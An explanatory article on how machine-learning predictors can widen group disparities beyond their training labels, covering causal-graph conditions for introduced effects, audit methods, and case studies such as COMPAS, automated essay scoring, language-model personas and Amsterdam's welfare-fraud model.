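Once adjusted for the models' accuracy, amplification was about as large as in the unbalanced data. Wang, Zhao and colleagues suspected that unlabelled features were the cause. If children often appear in cooking scenes, and appear more often with women than with men, a model may use children as a sign of cooking and so predict cooking more often for women. The model would then be using a correlate in place of other information, as in the résumé example, and the amplification would not be a failure of training. The comparison also favours finding amplification, because the second model received yes/no labels in one case and graded scores in the other, and graded scores can reveal more about gender.

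### Scoring English learners' science answers

In *BRIDGE the Gap*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied automated scoring of short written answers from California's eighth-grade science test. They focused on students still learning English, a group with very few high-scoring examples. Human raters had scored each answer 0, 1 or 2. The experiment used five questions, each with about 200,000 answers, about 30,000 of them from English learners.

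Wang, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT to predict the human scores. They used only 1% of the training answers, to imitate the small datasets common in educational testing. That left about 1,400 answers per question, including roughly 5 to 26 top-scoring answers from English learners. They repeated the training with 10 random seeds.

On all five questions, the model widened the gap between English learners and other students in the rate of top scores. The gap grew by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points, or 3.4% to 9.0% of the gap in the human scores, and each increase was statistically significant. Wang, Wu and colleagues attribute this to the scarcity of top-scoring answers from English learners. Training minimizes the average loss, which a handful of answers hardly affects, so the model learns what a good answer looks like mainly from fluent speakers.

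The data support this explanation only in part. Adding 20 real top-scoring answers from English learners to each training set lowered the average amplification from 1.2 to 0.9 points. Amplification fell clearly on three questions, hardly changed on one and rose slightly on another. The extra answers also made top scores more common among English learners in the training data, which could have narrowed the gap by itself. The model had to choose one of three scores for each answer, so rounding may also have contributed.

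Like most research on bias amplification, the experiment measured an overall gap. English-learner status could plausibly affect the score through writing style. Wang, Wu and colleagues found that a simple classifier could distinguish the two groups' answers fairly well even among answers with the same human score, so the answers contained the information the model would need to penalize style. An auditor could measure this effect by rewriting answers in the other group's style without changing their scientific content, then comparing how much the model's and human raters' scores change.

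## When the best possible predictor has an introduced effect

A developer who knows which variables influence which can sometimes rule out an introduced effect before collecting data or building a model, using a causal graph that includes the training setup. Ashurst and colleagues draw arrows from the features to the prediction Ŷ, and from the label Y and the prediction to a node U for the loss. They then assume that the model is the best predictor for its features. They use "incentive" only to describe what minimizes the loss. A setup has an incentive for introduced total variation if every best predictor widens the gap between groups, and they define an incentive for introduced effects in the same way.

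The graph can include variables that nobody can measure. For example, an auditor may know that ability influences both test scores and job performance. This knowledge is useful even without data on ability.

### Open and blocked paths

A path is any chain of arrows that links two variables, whichever way the arrows point. It can create an association between the variables at its ends, and knowing the value of a variable in the middle can remove that association or create one where there was none.

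In the hiring test, the path is gender → degree → result. Men pass slightly more often than women, but 51% of mathematics graduates pass whatever their gender. Knowing the degree therefore blocks the path. Knowing a common cause also blocks the path through it. In the résumé example, the path degree ← gender → score makes degree and score associated, but the association disappears among people of the same gender.

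A common effect does the opposite. In the music course, the path gender → early test ← aptitude creates no association between gender and aptitude, since half of each gender is able. But among students who failed the early test, 50 of the 525 women are able and none of the 475 men are, so gender is informative about aptitude once we know that a student failed. A collider is a variable where two arrows on a path meet head to head. It blocks the path unless we know its value, or the value of something it influences, such as admission to a class that requires a pass.

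The general rule is called d-separation. A set of known variables Z blocks a path if either of these is true:

- the path contains a variable in Z that is not a collider on that path
- the path contains a collider that is not in Z and has no descendant in Z (a descendant is a variable that it influences, directly or indirectly).

If Z blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given Z in every model that fits the graph. If a path stays open, the variables are d-connected, and they may or may not be dependent given Z.

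### Requisite features

A feature is requisite if it can still help predict the label once the other features are known. Formally, a feature W is requisite if it is d-connected to the loss U given the prediction and all the other features. At least one best predictor always uses only requisite features. Ashurst and colleagues take this result from earlier work on decision diagrams.

Whether a feature is requisite depends on which other features the model receives. The early music test is requisite when it is the only feature, because the path early test ← aptitude → final test is open. If the model also received aptitude, that path would be blocked and the early test would be useless. Gender by itself does not help to predict the final test, because half of the men and half of the women pass it. But gender becomes requisite when the model also receives the early test, because the early test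 is a collider and knowing its value opens the path from gender to aptitude.

### Gaps under any loss

The first theorem in the 2022 paper says that a best predictor may have to widen the group gap if some useful feature is associated with the protected attribute, and never has to otherwise. Exactly:

*A graph is compatible with a model in which every best predictor has positive introduced total variation if and only if some requisite feature is d-connected to A.*

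"Compatible" means that at least one choice of equations and loss function for that graph produces the result. Other choices may not.

One half of the proof covers the case where no requisite feature is d-connected to gender. The requisite features are then independent of gender, so a best predictor that uses only those features has the same average prediction for men and women. Its gap is zero, which cannot be larger than the gap in the labels.

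For the other half, Ashurst and colleagues construct a model with an introduced gap for every graph that meets the condition. If the feature influences the label, they use an extreme version of the hiring test in which all the men have one degree and all the women have the other. Under zero-one loss, the best predictor turns pass rates of 51% and 49% into predictions of 100% and 0%, so the introduced total variation is 0.98.

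A different construction covers features that share a cause with the label. In a simplified version, 60% of each group pass a test. For one group, the feature shows exactly who will pass, and for the other it is always blank. Under zero-one loss, the best predictor gets every result right in the first group and predicts a pass for everyone in the second. The predicted pass rates are therefore 60% and 100%, although the labels have no gap. Under squared loss, the best predictor would give everyone in the second group 0.6, so the average prediction would be 0.6 in both groups and the gap would disappear.

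### Extra conditions under squared loss

The second theorem covers squared loss and the other P-admissible losses, whose best predictor outputs the average label. These losses can create an incentive to widen the gap only if the model lacks the attribute and the attribute would improve its predictions. Exactly:

*Under a P-admissible loss, a graph is compatible with a model in which every best predictor has positive introduced total variation only if, in addition to the condition for any loss, A is not a feature and A is d-connected to U given the features.*

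The proof compares a group's average prediction with its average label:

E(Ŷ | a) = E(E(Y | features) | a) = E(E(Y | features, a) | a) = E(Y | a)

The first step follows from the type of loss. The middle step is valid if the attribute is already among the features or adds no information to them. The last step averages the result over everyone in the group. When the middle step is valid, each group's average prediction equals its average label, so the gap between groups is the same in the predictions as in the labels.

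In the hiring test, knowing the degree blocks the only path from gender to the result, so minimizing squared loss cannot widen the gap, whatever the pass rates are. In the résumé example, the direct path from gender to score stays open even when the degree is known, so the theorem does not rule out a wider gap.

The new condition tests whether a variable has value of information, meaning that the model could achieve a lower expected loss by receiving it. This value can be very small. In the music test, gender lowers the best achievable squared loss only from 0.0860 to 0.0851, yet the model introduces a gap of 0.04 without it. A developer who checked whether gender improved accuracy might reasonably conclude that it was not worth including.

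In *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters (2023) used value of information to judge whether an objective is fair. People first choose the "essential features", which would be legitimate to use even if they correlated strongly with the attribute. An objective is fair if the attribute has no value of information once those features are known. The idea is that optimising such an objective gives no reason to infer the attribute, so people don't need to look for proxies one by one. However, this tests the objective and does not compare a model's predictions with its labels.

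### Supplying the attribute

A corollary of the second theorem is that there is no incentive for introduced total variation under squared loss if the model receives the protected attribute. Ashurst and colleagues say this generalises an earlier observation about linear models.

Suppose the early music test lowered every woman's result by exactly 5 marks, and the best linear model added 0.8 points to its prediction for each mark. A model that received gender would add 4 points (5 × 0.8) to each woman's prediction, exactly offsetting the bias. In the original music test, the bias affects only some women, so using gender can correct only the group average.

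### Effects along chosen routes

The third theorem concerns introduced effects. In words, an introduced effect along a set of routes is possible if one of those routes goes from the attribute through a useful feature to the prediction. Exactly:

*A graph is compatible with a model in which every best predictor has a positive introduced effect along the routes P if and only if P contains a directed path A → … → W → Ŷ, where W is a requisite feature.*

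If P has no such path, the attribute has zero effect along P on the predictions of a best predictor that uses only requisite features. The introduced effect is then zero minus the size of the effect on the labels, so it cannot be positive. For the converse, Ashurst and colleagues reuse their earlier constructions, in which the attribute reaches the feature by a single path. Here that path is a causal path in P, so the introduced effect is at least as large as the introduced gap.

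In the résumé graph, the route is gender → degree → Ŷ. Degree is the model's only feature, and it is requisite because the paths degree → score and degree ← gender → score are both open. The condition therefore holds, so an introduced effect through degree is possible. Its size depends on the numbers and can be zero or negative.

Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, had already proved a condition of the same form for decisions in general, which determines the variables an optimal decision has to respond to. In their example, a lecturer who wants students to do well on a test decides whether to put a lecture online. The lecturer knows how many graduate students are in the class, which matters for the decision, and has seen the reviews of a recent paper, which are irrelevant to it. Some students may be ill, which would also matter, but the lecturer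 cannot know this in advance. Only the number of graduate students meets the condition, because it is both useful and known.

If P includes all the routes, the two conditions are the same for a predictor. We therefore cannot use the graph alone to distinguish a best predictor that must respond to gender from one that must respond to it more strongly than the labels do.

The route condition is narrower than the condition for gaps because it requires a causal route rather than an association. In one of the hiring examples from Jørgensen and colleagues, the protected attribute is whether an applicant will take parental leave. The employer wants to maximise the number of satisfied customers, which depends partly on hours worked and therefore on leave. The application contains clues about future leave, such as gender and age, but future leave does not influence the application. There is therefore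 no causal route from the attribute to the features, and an introduced effect is impossible. A model could still give lower scores to applicants who seem likely to take leave, and the condition for gaps correctly allows for this.

### Why the corollary does not extend to single routes

The third theorem applies whether or not the features include the attribute. Adding gender to the résumé model's features keeps the path gender → degree → Ŷ and creates a direct one, gender → Ŷ. The corollary guarantees only that each group's average prediction equals its average label.

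The résumé example with fair reviewers shows how little this guarantees. The reviewers respond to coding experience, which 75% of the men and 25% of the women have. If the model receives degree and gender but not coding experience, the best predictor ignores the degree and gives every man 5.5 and every woman 4.5. These scores match the average labels for men and women, so introduced total variation is zero. The introduced effect through degree is also zero. But the model scores applicants one point lower for being women, while gender has no direct effect on the reviewers' scores. A woman with coding experience gets 4.5 from the model and 6 from the reviewers.

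An introduced effect along one route is not always harmful. In the linear music example, gender lowers women's predictions by 4 points through the early test and raises them by 4 points directly. Neither effect is in the labels, so each route has an introduced effect of 4. The two effects cancel, which removes the test's bias from the predictions. An auditor who looked only at the route through the test would object to a model that treats every student fairly.

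### When each kind of effect matches the labels

Plečko and Bareinboim used a theorem about when squared loss introduces no effects to isolate the effect of rounding. If the model receives the attribute and all the mediators and confounders, and there is no hidden confounding, the direct, indirect and spurious effects on the score that minimizes squared loss equal those on the label.

This is because each of these effects is a difference between averages. Each average takes the outcome people would have with a given combination of attribute, confounders and mediators, and weights it by how often that combination arises. The weights are the same for the score and the label because the model uses people's actual mediators. The outcomes match on average because, without hidden confounding, the average label we observe for a combination is also the average an intervention would produce.

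This last step fails in the music test because aptitude is a hidden confounder. Men who passed the early test have a 0.907 chance of passing the final one, but if an intervention made every man pass the early test, their chance of passing the final one would still be 0.5, because their aptitude would not change. The best predictor uses the observed 0.907, so the early test affects the prediction but not the label. The fair résumé example violates a different assumption, since the model lacks a mediator, coding experience.

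With the original biased reviewers, supplying gender to the predictor satisfies the assumptions. The best predictor then gives men 6 and women 4 whatever their degree, so the introduced effect through degree disappears. Such a score automatically passes the equality test that Plečko and Bareinboim proposed for acceptable routes, but it reproduces the reviewers' full 2-point penalty for women.

The table applies the conditions for gaps to these examples and gives the values under squared loss.

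| Example | Features | Wider gap possible under any loss | Wider gap possible under squared loss | Introduced total variation | Introduced effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring test | Degree | Yes | No | 0 | None |
| Résumé, biased reviewers | Degree | Yes | Yes | −1.28 | 0.72 through degree |
| Résumé, biased reviewers | Degree, gender | Yes | No | 0 | None |
| Résumé, fair reviewers | Degree, gender | Yes | No | 0 | 1 direct |
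| Music test | Early test | Yes | Yes | 0.04 | 0.04 through early test |
| Music test | Early test, gender | Yes | No | 0 | 0.043 through early test, 0.038 direct |
| Music test | Early test, aptitude | No | No | 0 | None |

The route condition holds in every row, including two with no introduced effects, except the last. In the last row, aptitude is the only requisite feature and is independent of gender, so the theorems rule out an incentive for a gap or an introduced effect under any loss.

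### How often the gap appears

A graph that meets the conditions may still produce no introduced gap. For example, the résumé graph with degree as the only feature meets all of them, but with the original figures, the model narrows the gap. It widens the gap only if the reviewers strongly prefer statistics.

Ashurst and colleagues generated random causal models with six variables to see how often the best predictor's introduced total variation is positive. They sampled 1,000 models that met the condition for any loss and 1,000 that met the conditions for P-admissible losses. The introduced total variation exceeded 0.01 in 20% of the first set, under zero-one loss, and in 16% of the second, under a P-admissible loss. The results did not seem to depend much on the number of variables or the density of arrows.

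Introduced gaps therefore also occur outside specially constructed examples, although most of the random models had no introduced gap above 0.01. The percentages do not estimate how common such gaps are in real systems, because the variables in those systems are not related at random. The simulation also did not measure effects along routes, so the share of models with an introduced effect could be higher. A model can have such an effect even when its overall gap shrinks, as the résumé model does.

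### Limits of the conditions

The theorems can rule out an incentive, but confirming one requires data on how strongly the variables are related. Even ruling one out is rarely possible in practice, because gender influences so much of what appears on a résumé that some useful feature will almost always be connected to it. The conclusion also depends on the graph being correct, since a wrongly omitted arrow can make an open path look blocked.

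When the conditions fail, the theorems guarantee only that some best predictor lacks the introduced gap or effect. Other predictors that tie with it may have one. Suppose everyone has a 50% chance of passing a test, whatever their degree. Under zero-one loss, predicting a pass for mathematics graduates and a fail for statistics graduates is as accurate as any other rule. Degree is not requisite, but this rule would still create a gap of 0.6 if 80% of men and 20% of women studied mathematics. Squared loss avoids the problem because its only best prediction here is 0.5 for everyone.

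The theorems also apply only to the best possible predictor. For example, the decision tree that could split applicants only once had an introduced effect even though it received gender. With too little data or too simple a model, supplying the attribute may not even keep the overall gap the same.

### The open question about squared loss

Squared loss adds conditions to the theorem about gaps. Ashurst and colleagues found that it adds none to the theorem about routes if P contains only routes to the prediction, because there is then no effect on the labels to subtract. They left open whether it adds conditions when P also contains routes to the label, which is the case that matters for comparing a model with its labels.

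Their hiring test shows that a stricter condition must exist for at least some of these sets. The route gender → degree → Ŷ meets the existing condition, but the effect through degree is the same for predictions and labels, whatever numbers the test uses. This is because degree is the only direct cause of the result and no hidden factor links the two, so the best predictor under squared loss gives the true pass rate for each degree. Plečko and Bareinboim's theorem extends this to graphs where the attribute also directly affects the label.

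Squared loss introduces no effect along matching routes if three conditions hold: the model receives every direct cause of the label, it receives none of the label's consequences, and no hidden factor influences both the label and the features. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since leaving out a cause introduces no effect if that cause is unrelated to the attribute and the features. An exact condition would have to specify which missing variables matter for which routes.

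Later work does not appear to provide one. Carey (2024), a co-author of the paper, develops graphical conditions for several other incentives in the doctoral thesis *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*. The thesis also makes progress on value of information in problems with more than one decision, but it has no chapter on route effects under squared loss.

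## Measuring introduced effects in real systems

A causal graph can show that an introduced effect is possible, but measuring the effect also requires data. Ashurst and colleagues note that, for some routes, measurement requires the exact equations behind the graph too.

### The steps of an audit

1. Obtain the label, the prediction, the protected attribute and the mediators for the same people. They should be people the model did not train on. A model that has memorised its training labels will reproduce them for its training examples, which makes any introduced effect look too small.
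2. Draw the causal graph, including any common causes of the mediators and the label, and choose the routes to compare.
3. Estimate the effect along each route twice, with the label as the outcome and then with the prediction as the outcome. Use the same method both times, because two methods with different errors could produce a difference that has nothing to do with the model.
4. Report both effects with their signs, and put a margin of error on the difference.

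Outsiders often get stuck at the first step. Companies rarely publish their labels, and they may not record race at all.

### Estimating an effect through one mediator

Take the résumé example, with men as the baseline and no hidden common causes. The effect of gender through degree on an outcome T is

Σ_d E(T | a₀, d) × (P(d | a₁) − P(d | a₀))

This is the formula that gave the effect through department at Berkeley. The auditor computes it once with T = Y and once with T = Ŷ. The part about who chooses which degree is the same in both, so the difference simplifies to

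PSE(Ŷ) − PSE(Y) = Σ_d (E(Ŷ | a₀, d) − E(Y | a₀, d)) × (P(d | a₁) − P(d | a₀))

The first bracket is the model's average error among men with degree d. If that error is the same for every degree, the difference is zero. In the résumé example, the model scores male mathematicians 0.4 below their labels and male statisticians 1.6 below, so the difference is (−0.4 × −0.6) + (−1.6 × 0.6) = −0.72. An auditor can therefore start by tabulating the model's errors by degree within one gender.

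The closer a feature comes to being a perfect proxy, the harder its introduced effect is to measure, because the margin of error depends mostly on the size of the rarest group. Suppose the reviewers' scores also vary at random, with a standard deviation of 1 point among people of the same gender and degree. With 80 male mathematicians and 20 male statisticians, the 95% margin of error on the −0.72 is about 0.3. If 98 of the 100 men had taken mathematics and 98 of the 100 women statistics, the introduced effect would be larger, at 1.84, but the margin would be about 1.3, because the estimate would depend on the labels of two men. If no man had taken statistics, the data would not show how reviewers treat such men, and the auditor would have to assume an answer.

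A convenient way to get the margin is to resample people at random many times, recompute both effects each time and measure how much their difference varies. Calculating a separate margin for each effect and combining the two as if the estimates were independent can be badly wrong, as in the insurance test described earlier.

### Hidden common causes

The formula treats the association between mediator and outcome within a gender as an effect of the mediator. If something unmeasured influences both, the estimate will be wrong. The error is usually in the estimate for the labels, because an auditor who has the model and all its inputs can find out exactly how the prediction responds to each input, but nobody can do the same for the process that produced the labels.

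In the music example, an auditor without data on aptitude would apply the formula to the observed pass rates and get an effect on the labels of −0.043, although the true effect is zero. For the predictions of the model without gender, the formula correctly gives −0.0405. The auditor would therefore report an introduced effect of −0.002 instead of +0.04, and conclude that the model had slightly reduced an effect that it created.

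If the auditor can measure the common cause, the remedy is to apply the formula separately at each of its values z and then average:

Σ_z P(z | a₀) × Σ_d E(T | a₀, d, z) × (P(d | a₁, z) − P(d | a₀, z))

In the music example, students of equal aptitude have the same chance of passing the final test whatever their early result, so the effect on the labels comes out as zero, as it should. (The auditor would have to take women as the baseline. No able man fails the early test, so the data cannot show how such a man would do on the final.)

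A missing mediator can do less harm. If reviewers respond to coding experience but the auditor has data only on gender and degree, the auditor will count the effect through coding experience as part of gender's direct effect. The estimate of the effect through degree is still correct, as long as coding experience is unrelated to degree within each gender.

If the common cause is not in the data, a sensitivity analysis can show how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion. In *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues developed one for studies of human decisions. They estimate the risk or benefit of each decision from all the available information, compare groups at equal estimated risk, and then bound the true disparity according to how far the risk estimates might be off on average. They also warn against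 the opposite mistake, adjusting for too much. For instance, a study of loan denials that adjusts for zip code could hide redlining. Using data on 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City, they found that traditional tests can substantially understate disparities.

### Many mediators

Real data have too many combinations of features to tabulate, but an auditor can reweight people instead. To estimate the effect through degree, the auditor gives each man a weight equal to the share of women with his degree divided by the share of men with it. Male mathematicians get a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and male statisticians a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The men's average model score falls from 5.36 to 4.64, the same change of −0.72 as before. With many features, the auditor can get the weights from a model that estimates the probability that a person with those features is a woman.

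Plečko and Bareinboim give estimators of this kind for the direct, indirect and spurious effects. For the direct effect, the auditor fits a function f(a, w, z) that predicts the outcome from the attribute, the mediators w and the confounders z, and then averages the following over everyone in the data:

(f(a₁, w, z) − f(a₀, w, z)) × P(a₀ | w, z) / P(a₀)

The bracket is the change in the outcome when the attribute switches and everything else stays the same. The weight makes the sample resemble the baseline group. The individual terms in this average show whether an effect is spread evenly or comes from a few people.

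Their method groups all the mediators and measures their combined effect, so an introduced effect through one mediator could cancel an opposite one through another. Separating the mediators is sometimes impossible even with perfect data. Suppose degree affects the score both directly and by leading to internships, and an auditor wants to measure only the effect through internships. The auditor would need to know which degree each person would have chosen as a man and which as a woman, and nobody can observe both.

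Software can now automate much of this analysis. *CausalFairnessInAction* (Mahajan, 2025) describes an open-source Python package from Amazon that splits a group gap into the three kinds of effect. For a model trained on US census data to predict high incomes, the package split a gap of about 20 percentage points between men and women into 16.5 points of direct effect and 3.9 through education and occupation. For a recidivism model trained on the Broward County records, it split a 32.6-point gap between Black and white defendants into 15.4 points of direct effect, 7.1 through mediators and 10.1 from confounders such as age. These results describe only the predictions, so an auditor would have to run the same analysis on the labels and subtract to find how much the models introduced. The auditor also has to supply the causal graph, and Mahajan notes that there is little basis for choosing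 between graphs when experts propose different ones.

### Recidivism scores

Plečko and Bareinboim made both estimates for COMPAS, the Broward County risk score. The outcome was whether a defendant reoffended within two years, the confounders were age and gender, and the mediators were juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge. They use real data but present the analysis as a story in which an invented court ruling has approved the indirect and spurious routes and a team from ProPublica checks the score against that ruling.

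| Route from race | Effect on reoffending | Effect on the COMPAS score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Not distinguishable from zero | Significant |
| Through offences and charge | Present | Smaller than on reoffending |
| Spurious (age and gender) | Present | Not distinguishable from the effect on reoffending |

The score had an introduced effect along the direct route and a negative one through criminal history. The direct effect came mainly from a small minority of defendants. Turning the scores into yes/no decisions had a further effect along every route.

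The "direct" effect here covers every pathway that is not in the graph. ProPublica reported in 2016 that the COMPAS questionnaire does not ask about race, so the direct effect presumably runs through answers that Plečko and Bareinboim did not have, perhaps about family or neighbourhood. The outcome is also not strictly the training label. COMPAS scored these defendants before it was known whether they would reoffend, so the company cannot have trained the score on their records. The comparison shows how the score departs from what it is supposed to predict, which matters in its own right, but it does not isolate what training added.

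Researchers using other methods have also found that race affects the scores. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) used weighting, matching and a machine-learning method called a causal forest to compare defendants with similar characteristics. They estimated that Black defendants received risk scores 12% to 19% higher than comparable defendants of other races, and Hispanic defendants 5% to 9% higher.

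They then tested whether a simple model would make this worse. They labelled defendants with COMPAS scores of 6 to 10 as high risk, trained a logistic regression to predict the label, and compared how often each group was high risk. Black defendants were 2.07 times as likely as other defendants to be high risk in the labels, and 2.66 times as likely in the model's predictions. The rate for other defendants fell from 48.2% of the rate for Black defendants to 37.6%, so the distance from equality grew from 51.8% to 62.4%. This relative increase of 20.58% was highly significant in a permutation test.

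The 20.58% describes an overall gap. It does not show which routes grew, because Cofone and Khern-am-nuai used causal methods on the original scores but not on the comparison between labels and predictions. It is also a ratio, which can change even when the difference between groups does not. For example, if the high-risk rates had been 48% and 23% in the labels and 40% and 15% in the predictions, the ratio would have changed by about as much as it did, but the difference would have stayed at 25 points and introduced total variation would have been zero.

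Cofone and Khern-am-nuai attribute the increase to the model predicting risk from traits that correlate with being Black. This is plausible, and it is the mechanism in the résumé example. But the model's outputs were yes/no, so rounding could have produced some or all of the increase. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also infer that COMPAS probably amplified the bias in its own data by at least as much. The experiment does not support this, because its labels were the COMPAS scores themselves. Testing the inference would require the labels used to build COMPAS, which are not public.

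### Intensive care and government pay

Plečko and Bareinboim also applied an illustrative triage scheme to real patient records from the intensive care unit of a Boston hospital. In the scheme, a model scores each patient's risk of dying in hospital or staying in intensive care for more than ten days, and the half with the highest scores stay in the most acute unit. The protected attribute is race, and the analysis compares African-American and white patients. Sex, age and chronic illness are confounders, and the mediators are the diagnosis and clinical measurements such as blood lactate and a score for organ failure.

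Along the direct route, Black patients were less likely than similar white patients to have the outcome, and therefore less likely to get an acute bed. Rounding the scores increased this direct effect as well as the indirect and spurious effects, so all three effects of race were larger in the decisions than in the outcomes. As in the recidivism data, a small minority of patients accounted for much of the increase in the direct effect.

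The direction of the other two effects is unclear. Plečko and Bareinboim report negative values and conclude that these routes gave Black patients a better chance of acute care, but by their definitions a negative value should mean a worse chance. They read the sign that way in a third example, which uses 2018 census data on US government employees to decide who gets a starting bonus. In that example, a model predicts who earns more than $50,000. Both the direct route and the route through family, education and work favoured men, and rounding added significantly only to the direct one.

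In the hospital example, an introduced effect would be hard to judge even if the estimates were exact. A bed in the acute unit is a benefit, and the outcome is death or a long stay. A lower measured risk for Black patients could mean that they were healthier than their records suggested. It could also mean that they left intensive care sooner for other reasons, in which case the label would be a poor measure of need.

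### Language models compared with surveys

All of these models take people's features as given, but a language model can also generate them. Asked to write about a 30-year-old Black woman, it will supply her education and income as well as the outcome the researcher is studying, and each may depend on race differently than it does in reality. *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Plečko, 2026) extended the comparison of routes to this case and tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download.

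He took three US surveys from 2023 and drew 8,192 people from each. He used two of them to compare white respondents with a minority group of African-American and Hispanic respondents, one on monthly marijuana use and the other on diabetes. He used the third to compare men and women on whether they earn less than $50,000 a year. The effects in the survey data were as follows, in percentage points with 95% margins of error. A positive number means a higher rate for minority respondents or women.

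| Outcome | Direct | Through mediators | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marijuana use | −3.8 ± 1.8 | 0.2 ± 0.7 | 1.8 ± 1.0 |
| Diabetes | 5.7 ± 2.0 | 2.7 ± 1.3 | −5.2 ± 1.3 |
| Low income | 10.4 ± 1.9 | 0.3 ± 1.3 | 0.5 ± 2.7 |

Plečko then replaced real data with the language model's output in three stages. In the first, the model received all of a real respondent's data except the outcome and wrote a short story that included the outcome. In the second, it also generated the mediators, such as education and income. In the third, it generated all of the person's details. Another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracted the answers from each story. A human checked 140 answers and found that about 5% of the stories were inconclusive. Llama's answers matched the human's on 96.4% of the rest.

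The first stage most resembles an ordinary predictor, because people's features come from the real world and only the outcome comes from the model. Differences at the later stages can also arise because the model gives minority respondents the wrong education or age.

To estimate the effects, Plečko combined a model of the outcome with a model of who belongs to which group. The combined estimate is reliable in large samples if either model is correct. With three routes, three stages and three surveys, he estimated 27 effects for each language model. He classed an effect as reversed if its sign differed from the survey's, and otherwise as amplified if it was larger than in the survey or dampened if it was smaller.

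| Model | Amplified | Dampened | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 15% | 56% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 30% | 59% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 41% | 33% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44% | 30% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 44% | 15% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 44% | 11% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 37% | 56% | 7% |
| Phi-4 | 22% | 56% | 22% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 44% | 48% | 7% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 15% | 41% | 44% |

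Amplification thus ranges from 15% to 44% and reversal from 7% to 44%. These seem to be shares of all nine survey effects, although Plečko describes them as shares of the effects that put the protected group at a disadvantage. Two of the nine are advantages, namely minority respondents' lower marijuana use on the direct route and their lower diabetes risk from being younger. Counting only the seven disadvantages would give 21 effects per model across the three stages, but every percentage in the table corresponds to a whole number out of 27, the total for all nine.

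A bigger problem is that three of the nine survey effects are indistinguishable from zero. For example, the effect of race on marijuana use through education and income is 0.2 points, with a margin of error of 0.7. A model counts as amplifying this effect if its own effect is above 0.2, and as reversing it if its own is even slightly below zero. A third of the classifications use such baselines, so the percentages are a rough guide at best. The individual cases with large effects and reported margins of error are better evidence.

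One example is Gemma 3 27B's predictions of marijuana use. In the survey, minority respondents were 3.8 percentage points less likely to use marijuana than white respondents of the same age, sex, education and income. When Gemma supplied the mediators and the outcome, they were 4.3 points more likely (± 2.9). The spurious effect grew from 1.8 to 6.7 points. With all routes added together, minority respondents went from about 2 points less likely to use marijuana to nearly 11 points more likely. The introduced effect along the direct route is only 4.3 − 3.8 = 0.5 points, because the definition compares the sizes of the effects and ignores their signs. The signed difference of 8.1 points describes the change much better.

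Qwen 3.5 27B reversed the effects of minority status on diabetes when it invented whole people. Among real respondents, the direct effect of belonging to a minority was +5.7 points, and the effect through education, income, weight and exercise was +2.7. Among the people Qwen invented, these effects were −1.8 (± 1.6) and −6.3 (± 1.5). A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to screen could miss people at higher risk.

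Models from the same developer were no more alike in their effects than models from different developers. Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B, which come from different developers, were the most similar pair, more alike than the two Gemma models. With only ten models, the test could easily miss a real similarity among models from the same developer, but an auditor should not assume that a result for one model carries over to a larger model in the same family.

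The study compares the models' stories with survey data, but language models train on text rather than on survey answers as labels. In that text, minority characters may well use marijuana more often than minority survey respondents do. Gemma might have exaggerated a stereotype in the text or only reproduced it, and the study does not show which. The instruction to write a story may also have encouraged stereotypes. The results show that these models' stories differ from American survey data by different amounts along different routes. They do not measure introduced effects as Ashurst and colleagues define them, because that would require knowing the corresponding effects in the training text.

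### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

A full audit needs a deployed system whose owner has the labels and will let outsiders use them. Amsterdam came close to meeting these conditions with Smart Check, its attempt at a fair model for detecting welfare fraud. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, an investigation with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, followed the project. Smart Check sorted benefit applications by whether they deserved investigation, and an employee then checked them. The Dutch Algorithm Register, a government list of such systems, records that the model trained on historical data and used 15 data points. According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, the information came from municipal records of details such as addresses, family composition, income, assets and earlier claims.

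Early tests showed ethnic bias, and the city adjusted the model to remove it. The model was still biased when the city tried it on real applications, and it was no better than the caseworkers it was meant to replace. The city ended the project in 2024.

The city disclosed the model, the code and extensive documentation when a reporter asked, but European data protection law barred it from sharing how the model had scored real applicants. The journalists therefore sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the data and returned aggregate results. Lighthouse Reports believes this was the first arrangement of its kind.

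The same arrangement would work for introduced effects. The estimates in this section are all averages, so an auditor could send the code that computes them without seeing individual records. The results would show whether, for example, ethnic background had a larger effect through family composition on the model's scores than on the caseworkers' past decisions. *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes bias in the model without dividing it by route or subtracting the effects in the labels, so it does not show how much of the bias the model learned from the caseworkers' decisions and how much it added.

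Such an audit would also lack labels for applicants who were not investigated, if the city learns whether an application was sound only by investigating it. The labeled applicants would then be those whom caseworkers or the model already found suspicious, and effects estimated from them may not hold for applicants in general.

### When nobody can see the labels

Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental tool for scoring résumés. The tool marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club", and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon had trained it on résumés sent to the company over ten years, most of them from men. The case may well be a real instance of the résumé example, but Amazon did not publish the labels, and at least three explanations fit what Reuters described.

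Recruiters may have penalised applicants for women's clubs and colleges exactly as much as the tool did. The tool would then have copied their prejudice, and its introduced effect through clubs and colleges would be zero. Or recruiters may have ignored clubs and colleges but favoured men, whom they could recognise by name. If the tool did not receive names, it would instead have penalised words that indicated an applicant was a woman, and the whole effect would be introduced. Finally, recruiters may have judged applicants fairly, on some qualification that fewer of the women had and that was missing from the tool's inputs. The whole effect would again be introduced, even though the labels were fair.

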